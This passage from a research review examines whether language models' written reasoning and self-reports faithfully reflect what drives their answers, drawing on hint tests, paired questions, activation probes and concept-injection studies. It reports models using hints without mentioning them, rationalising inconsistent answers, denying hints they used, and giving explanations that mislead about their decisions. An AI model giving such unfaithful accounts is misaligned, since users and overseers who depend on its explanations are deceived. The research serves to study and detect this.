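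The professor's remark may have led the model to write about Sydney's size and its foreign offices, and those sentences may have led it to the answer. In that case, the reasons it gave did influence its answer, but it left out why it accepted such weak reasons. Much the same is true of Oliver, the gullible conspiracy theorist. Alternatively, the remark may have led the model directly to "Sydney", with the written reasons having no effect on the answer. The model fails a hint test in both cases, because the test checks only whether its reasoning mentions the professor's remark.

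An experimenter can test whether the written reasoning carries the professor's influence by placing that reasoning after the original question, with the professor removed. If the model still answers "Sydney", the text was enough to carry the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used a form of this analysis and found that hints could act partly through reasoning that never mentioned them. In another test, replacing reasoning that did not mention the hint with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still be true and may have contributed to the answer.

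Zaman and Srivastava's other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that followed the hint and $c$ the number of those that mentioned it. For one small model and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 tries. But a model that mentions the professor in only 16 of 128 responses, or one in eight, already scores about 0.9. The measure shows that the model *can* mention the hint, which is little comfort to a user who reads one response. For hints in the metadata or in a visual pattern, extra tries hardly helped.

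Written reasoning can contain false statements as well as omissions, even if the rest of it is good. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

### Yes to both, or no to both

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences on models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again in a separate conversation with the two things swapped.

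In one example, Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, so the river is further north, and it correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they show, the model wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but a model that believed the second would have used it for both questions.

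The team ran 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three things held:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
3. It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
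|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length do much better, but the lowest rate represents only two pairs, and at that reasoning budget the model often declined to answer for lack of information. When the researchers let it reason for longer, it declined less often, and some of the answers it gave instead were rationalisations. They also estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. This is higher than the best models' rates, so the differences among those models may not mean much. All of these models are now old.

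A rival explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and that it then reasons faithfully from them. This doesn't explain the geography example, where the model had the same facts both times but changed its argument. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts likewise stayed the same. The researchers also found that, before the model had written any reasoning, its activations partly revealed whether it leaned towards yes or no.

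They then looked for gaps in the reasoning on problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for $n = 2$, found that it failed, said it had carefully examined the constraints, and correctly concluded that only $n = 1$ works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. The written steps don't support the conclusion, so the model must have reached it some other way, perhaps by guessing.

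### Reading the activations

Tests that look inside the network can detect influences that the text leaves out. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models mathematical problems, many of them impossible because information was missing or contradictory. They trained one simple classifier to read from the activations whether a problem was solvable, and another to read whether the model's response would describe it as solvable. The classifiers relied on different activation patterns. When the researchers added a strong cue that a problem might be impossible, the second reading changed much more often than the first. In one model, only the second reading changed in 55.2% of cases, and only the first in 8.4%. A model's activations can apparently indicate that a problem is impossible even when the model writes out a solution.

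Xiros and colleagues also cite Mirtaheri and Belkin, who found that a model's activations before it began writing its reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint. These predictions were about as accurate as another model's assessments based on the finished reasoning. The hint's influence was therefore already present at the start, though this doesn't show whether it later affected the answer through the written reasoning.

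Even when a model doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning may involve the same concepts the model uses when it answers directly, and describe that process fairly well. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations when it answered at once with those when it answered after reasoning. When the researchers removed the internal patterns active both times from the direct answer, the answer's probability dropped sharply, whereas removing random other patterns did almost nothing. However, they took the activations just before the model answered and used only cases in which both answers agreed, so some of the shared patterns may simply represent the answer. Patterns with a strong effect on the answer also didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

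Activations can also help to catch unfaithful reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on how activations changed during the reasoning. On five sets of examples already labelled for faithfulness, it scored about 0.75 for one model and 0.74 for another, where guessing would score 0.5. For the first model, a language model that judged only the text averaged less than 0.58, so readers who rely on the text alone are evidently not much better than chance. The classifier, however, can be no more reliable than the labels it learned from.

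### Where the premises come from

Suppose the embassy reasoning passes all of these tests. When an experimenter changes "the capital is Canberra" to "the capital is Melbourne", the model answers "Melbourne", and she finds no sign of another influence in the activations. She then has a good explanation of why the model concludes that the embassy is in Canberra, but she still doesn't know why it wrote that Canberra is the capital. If the model had added that it learned this from an encyclopedia, she could test whether that sentence also affected the answer, but not whether it was true.

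The conclusion can even determine the premise. Among the unfaithful pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues found, models commonly changed a fact to suit the answer. For example, when asked whether one film came out later than another, a model might give one release date for a film, then a different date when the question was reversed. The date could still pass the inserted-error test, because the answer might change if an experimenter altered it, even though the model would have given that date only because it was already leaning towards yes.

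## Do stated reasons predict what a model does in altered cases?

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives his age as the deciding factor. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network by changing his age and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. They can then change something the model treated as irrelevant, such as his blood sugar, and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. The dispositional account of basing calls for this counterfactual test.

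A single case proves little. If the patient also has severe chest pain, the model may give the same diagnosis when his age is changed, even though it had used his age. If the model's answers vary from run to run, its diagnosis may also change for reasons unrelated to age. The test is more informative over thousands of cases, where it shows whether a model's explanations generally help someone predict its answers.

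### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted an alternative to planted hints, because better models fall for hints less often, which leaves hint tests with little to measure. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model reads a short description, for example of a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol. It says whether he has heart disease and explains its answer.
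2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case. It guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The team used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics including diabetes, income, employees who quit and moral dilemmas. Five different models served as predictors. The measure, which they call normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

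$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. The predictors used to get 30 cases in 100 wrong and now get 20 wrong. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 14 predictions and spoiled four. A score of zero means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means that they misled the predictors on average.

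Explanations reduced prediction errors for all 18 models, by between 11.0% and 36.5%, but only the best models reached about a third. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models, and more reasoning helped only a little. The topic mattered much more. Averaged over the models, explanations removed 42.8% of the errors about diabetes but only 6.0% of those about moral dilemmas.

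The design answers some of Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections to tests that alter the input. One objection is that altered inputs are often unnatural, and a model may react to the oddness. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by drawing most of their altered cases from real data. Another is that models give different answers to identical inputs. To see how much this mattered, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions many times, and calculated that a predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains only a minority of what the explanations failed to convey.

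### An explanation that misleads

In one moral dilemma, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When researchers swapped the men and women, the same principle still favoured going straight, but the model chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

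Someone who relied on the explanation would have predicted the wrong answer, while someone who ignored it and guessed that the model prefers to spare women would have been right. Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Most of these cases don't seem to involve a hidden social bias. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their sex, race or age was. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the factors most relevant to the task.

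### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Mayne and colleagues also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between a self-report and an informed outsider's guess. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, written for the same answer to the same case, and measured how much the substitutes helped the predictors.

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
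|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, a model's own explanation predicted its behavior in altered cases better than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage might come from reasoning that a model wrote before it answered, but the Gemma models don't write any and still had a small advantage.

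However, an explanation from a model that had taken no part in the decision gave about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth could also arise without access to the decision. A model that gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses patients may also tend to mention age when it explains diagnoses, without using anything it computed in this case. The other models were also explaining their own answers rather than trying to work out how the first model makes decisions, so an outsider that had studied the first model's earlier choices might well have done better.

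### Comparing the stated reason with past choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) built such an outsider. They asked four small models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

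From 400 such problems per topic, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using a standard statistical method called logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight on that attribute. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is one level better on safety and nothing else differs, efficacy contributes +2 and safety −1.5. The sum is +0.5 if we ignore the constant $\beta_0$, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A, with efficacy as the main driver.

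On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes of nearly equal weight. The mismatch rate was 42% where the weights were closest and 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models hardly ever gave it as their reason, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

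The formula summarises behaviour and could be wrong about what drove a particular choice. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one the formula identified, and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the model's changed it in 36.0%. So the stated reason often mattered, but an outsider with a record of the model's choices could better identify what influenced them.

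Freedman and Toni also showed the same problems to the same models in a fresh conversation and asked them to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the formula's driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reasons the models gave with their choices. Having just made a decision apparently didn't make a model better overall at explaining it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study, except that the outsider here was the same model, presumably with the same priorities.

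### Reports that change when they shouldn't

A good explanation should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this on models' reports of how a task was going. These reports are not quite reasons for an answer, but they may be unreliable in the same way. Four models (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

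The models could also call a tool described as clearing their internal caches and resetting them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although no model ever completed the task. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, went from "frustrated" and a 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3. A tool that checked the system's status had little or no effect on most of the models. The reset tool's soothing description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool's reply was neutral.

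Szeider points out that the experiment held the state of the task fixed, but not necessarily the state of the model. The description may have changed something in the network that the ratings then reflected accurately, just as a patient who feels better after a sugar pill isn't misreporting his pain. If so, the ratings weren't invented, but they are still not a reliable measure of progress on the task.

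In another condition, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat the soothing language as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. The placebo reading is a weaker defence here, because the models were told to report on the submissions, which were all still failing. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool in this condition, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

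### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could try to improve explanations by training models on correct ones. Li and colleagues did this using multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". They ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint, then used the results to train a copy of the model to say how removing the hint would affect the answer. On new questions, the copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size given the same training, and 8.9% for Qwen without the training. The untrained Qwen almost always said its answer would stay the same, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

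The copy can do this well without knowing why the hint worked. It can read the question, so it could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers. Llama would do worse at this because its own answers would often differ from Qwen's.

Similarity may also explain part of the advantage in another of the team's tasks, describing what kinds of text activate a given internal pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, learned to do this about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

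Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test in which neither common sense nor imagining a single choice would help much. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth might love low ceilings and hate natural light. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

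The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices revealed was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models not trained on the characters' choices scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos wasn't enough to report the weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers know of for people, about 0.80.

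This experiment comes closer than the hint experiments to testing whether a model can give the grounds for a belief. The model can read a hint in its prompt, but Macbeth's preference about ceilings is stored only in its weights. It can still report that preference, at least roughly.

The second round of training also improved reports about characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to describe the preferences the researchers had given them. But the preferences a model has without special training are often ordinary, so its reports could also improve if it got better at guessing what most people want from a condo.

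### One learned habit or two

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might teach it to choose low ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* raises this problem and quotes earlier research by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained to take risks also described themselves as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tendency had produced the description or the training data had produced both.

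If the report is a second habit, it should be left behind when the behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this doesn't always happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using correct explanations of its behaviour *before* the training. The training also penalised the model for drifting away from its old answers:

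$$\text{loss} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift from old answers}.$$

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat. Suppose it used to answer A with the hint and B without it, but now answers B both times. Its training examples then wrongly imply that removing the hint would change its answer. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% in one about refusing requests.

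In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer questions full of invented words, without giving it explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint from these questions 90.5% of the time, which a model that had only memorised a description of its former self would not do. A model that hadn't learned the answers performed at chance. Even when Qwen learned from Llama's explanations, which were true of Qwen in only 53% of cases, it described its own behaviour more accurately than Llama's, though less accurately than before.

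The effect depends on how the model is trained. Without the penalty for drift, the model explained its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model while it learns, but their experiment with different learning rates is evidence against this being the full explanation.

They also looked for a connection inside the network by copying activations from one question to another at many points and measuring the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation evidently used much of the same computation as the answer. That would also be true if the model produced its explanation by internally answering the question again, so the result is better evidence that the model can access its own tendencies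 than that it can identify what causes them.

### A test for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether a model's reports and choices have a common source without first checking whether the reports are true. Their model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose for Plunkett and colleagues' characters well before it could describe the characters' preferences, so they could compare an earlier version with a later one. The correlation between reports and choices was 0.25 for the earlier version and 0.83 for the later one.

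They then taught both versions the preferences of new characters, one character at a time, storing what the model learned in a small set of additional weights. This produced 32 pairs of models that were trained on identical examples and chose almost equally well. In each pair, only the model built on the later version reported its preferences accurately.

For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the added weights contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. This produced two long lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which they compared using

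$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. In both groups, contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the accurate models, but peaked eleven layers later in the inaccurate ones.

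These scores only estimate what each part does, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested the parts directly. They kept the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much performance on the other task remained. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of performance. If a few parts drive both the choices and the reports, the reports probably aren't a separate habit.

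The test can't yet tell whether an individual model reports accurately, because the scores of the two groups overlap. It may also be detecting something other than accurate reporting, since all the accurate models in the main comparison came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version. Something else about longer training might have made the two tasks share more of the network. The preferences were also unusually simple, with five weights that the researchers chose.

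The overlap suggests that a model could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately but through a process unrelated to how it chooses. Such a model would pass every test that compares its stated preferences with its choices, but it might keep giving the same description after its preferences had changed.

### Prediction without access

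Predictive success alone doesn't show that a model has access to the causes of its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but it hadn't. Its account would still help someone who had never learned to add predict its answers to many other sums. Freedman and Toni's formula predicted four in five choices from ratings and past choices, without information about the network's internal states. To show access, an experimenter has to change a cause of the behaviour and find that this changes the model's report.

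Sceptics can therefore accept most of what Mayne and colleagues found. If a model usually decides for the usual reasons, explanations that cite those reasons will predict its choices, no matter who writes them. The sceptics' best evidence is that another model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own, and that models in a fresh conversation identified what drove a choice as often as models that had just made it.

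The trained models are better evidence for the more hopeful view. Guo and colleagues' model correctly described behaviour that its training explanations had got wrong, and the intervention by Atkinson and colleagues suggests that a model's choices and its reports about them can share a source. But these were small or medium-sized models with special training for narrow tasks. In the ordinary models that Mayne and colleagues tested, self-explanation had an advantage of two to four percentage points.

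None of these experiments tests whether giving a reason commits a model to it, because the models couldn't see their earlier reasons when they were given the altered cases. Still, GPT-5.2's answers in the trolley case seem faulty on the commitment view too. It endorsed a general principle, then broke it when the men and women swapped places. If its commitments extend beyond a single conversation, that is a fault regardless of what caused either choice.

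Training a model to give explanations that match its behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did, wouldn't correct that fault. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also train a model to behave as its explanations say it does. This would be more like a person keeping her word. An explanation that is wrong about how a model decides can still describe how it should decide. For GPT-5.2, acting on its explanation would mean learning to go straight in both cases.

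## Do self-reports depend on internal states?

If a model says that Canberra came to mind at once, the sentence may depend on something that happened in the network, or it may just be the sort of thing people write when asked about their thoughts. Asking the model more questions won't settle which. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey points out that training data includes many demonstrations of introspection, so a model learns how introspective answers sound whether or not it can introspect. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* calls this training in acting, but allows that introspection might be the easiest way for a network to play the part if it already worked much as people do.

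To check a self-report, researchers need to know what the network was representing, which they usually don't. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known pattern into the network and asking the model whether it notices anything.

### Putting a known pattern into the network

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations $h$ at one layer, just before it replied. Subtracting its average activations for the same prompt with other words leaves a list of numbers that roughly represents bread:

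$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \text{average}(h_{\text{other words}}).$$

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one. On the injection trials, a program added the pattern to the activations at a chosen layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

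$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to neurosurgery. A "yes" on an injection trial is a hit, and a "yes" on any other trial is a false alarm. Hits mean little without the false alarms, because a model that always says yes never misses.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it made sense, answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The order mattered because a model that had already used the word might have inferred the injection from its own text. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's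 released models reported one. Anthropic has since replaced these 2025 models.

Most trials failed. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones made the model write about the injected concept instead of reporting the injection. With "vegetables" injected, one model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. With "ocean" injected, one wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even the successful reports contained details that Lindsey thinks the model may have made up, such as Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing after an injection of "constellations".

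Lindsey ruled out two simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. The success rate also barely changed, at 18%, when the prompt let the model talk about any concept, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought only to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. But when Lindsey didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies looked introspective. The ability seems to depend heavily on telling the model what to look for.

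### Words the model didn't choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary question about reasons. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", into Claude's reply. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

It could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. To test whether it also used its earlier internal states, Lindsey injected the pattern for bread while the network processed the sentence, before the word appeared. The text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. Injecting the pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal states, which the conversation did not show.

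It is less clear that the model consulted a record of what it had intended. The injection may have made "bread" seem a more natural response to the sentence, so the model could have judged how well the word fitted without recalling any plan. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model can do that and still get the wrong associations from the sentence.

After accepting the word, the model made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. In fact, a researcher had put it there. The model's answer to "did you mean to say that?" depended on its earlier state, but its answer to "why?" was a confabulation of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described.

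### When models say no by default

Post-training often teaches chatbots to deny that they have thoughts, which could hide an ability to detect injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested this on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They found the direction in its activations that promotes refusals and removed it. The model then detected far more injections, though false alarms also rose somewhat.

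Explaining introspection to a model can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's stored keys and values for an earlier exchange, then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. In one condition, the prompt included a document that explained how a network can draw on its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table gives the rate of "yes" answers for Gemma and the probability of "yes" for Qwen.

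| Model and condition | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ordinary version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

A model can get more hits by becoming more sensitive or just by saying yes more readily. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity,

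$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. For Gemma without its refusal direction, $d'$ is about 1.8. For the ordinary version it can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, but if the true rate were one in a thousand, $d'$ would be about 1.9. So removing the refusal direction may only have made the model readier to report what it could already detect. That would support Macar and colleagues' view that models have more of this ability than they normally show.

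Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of the same thing inside Qwen, which seemed to contain evidence of the injection that rarely reached its output. When they converted the activations at each layer into the answer those activations favoured, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few.

But no prompt brings this out reliably. The question that worked best with Qwen asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without describing the procedure. When the researchers added meaningless filler text, the model was right 84% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection *reduced* accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

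Macar and colleagues also traced when the ability appears in training. After pretraining alone, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, hits first exceeded false alarms after a stage of post-training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Training one small addition to the network raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't in the training, without more false alarms. However, this training may have created a new ability instead of revealing an existing one.

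### Detecting an injection but misnaming it

Models often can't identify what they have detected. With its refusal direction removed, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections but detected and correctly named only 24.1%, fewer than two in five of those it detected. Lederman and Mahowald found the same problem in other large open models. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as "apple", and the models produced them sooner than right ones. This looks similar to Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study, in which students who had been influenced by "ocean-moon" explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent.

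The network seems to detect injections through one process and name them through another. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma has a set of internal patterns that promote the answer "no" by default. Injections of many concepts activate other patterns that suppress this default, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate processing in later layers. A model can therefore report that something is unusual without having identified it.

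Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results by giving Qwen a list of nine concepts to choose from. Their readings of a late layer identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. Overall, with the best of 24 prompts, the readings contained 52% of the information needed to identify the injected concept every time. The signal again weakened before it reached the output.

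### A push towards "yes"

The simplest sceptical explanation is that an injection just shifts the scores from which the model picks its answer. *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of these experiments in open models, raises this kind of doubt. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})}},$$

where $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ are the network's scores for the two words. Suppose "no" normally leads by 3 points, which makes the probability of "yes" about 5%. If an injection muddles the network enough to cut the lead to 1 point, the probability rises to 27%. The model then seems to have detected something, although the injection might have done the same to its answer to any other question.

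Under this explanation, the choice of control questions matters a lot. If the question is whether people can breathe underwater, "no" might lead by 12 points, and cutting that lead to 10 makes no visible difference. A fair control question has to start out about as uncertain as the question about injections.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't, but many people think they do). Injections raised the probability of "yes" to these by up to 25.8 percentage points, and to the question about injections by up to 39.1 points. Under several prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injections. A general push towards "yes" therefore probably explains part of the effect.

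A general push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain all of the detections. Random noise of the same size as the injected patterns hardly changed Qwen's answers. Macar and colleagues reasoned that if detection depended on a single direction towards "yes", injecting a pattern along that direction might trigger detection, but injecting its opposite shouldn't. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections triggered detection. This means something in the network responds to disturbances as such, at least some of the time.

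### What the reports are about

That response could still be too crude to count as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a convincing test must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the model's input. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the network has to represent a fact such as "my normal state was altered", not just react to the change. This resembles Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It would detect many injections accurately without monitoring its own state in any interesting sense.

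Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had shown Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label that depended on the activations the sentence produced. After enough examples, the model could label new sentences, apparently by observing its own activations. But in one version of the task, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the representations of the words before the network had processed them. In another version, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

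Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test about beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The test gives a model text that contradicts something it has learned, such as a statement that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the network favoured each answer internally, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the answer it had learned and 42% for the one in the text. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and scored up to 57% and 50%. They suspect that knowing how common the names are is enough to make these predictions. The model may have been predicting how strongly a belief of this kind usually holds up, much as an informed outsider would.

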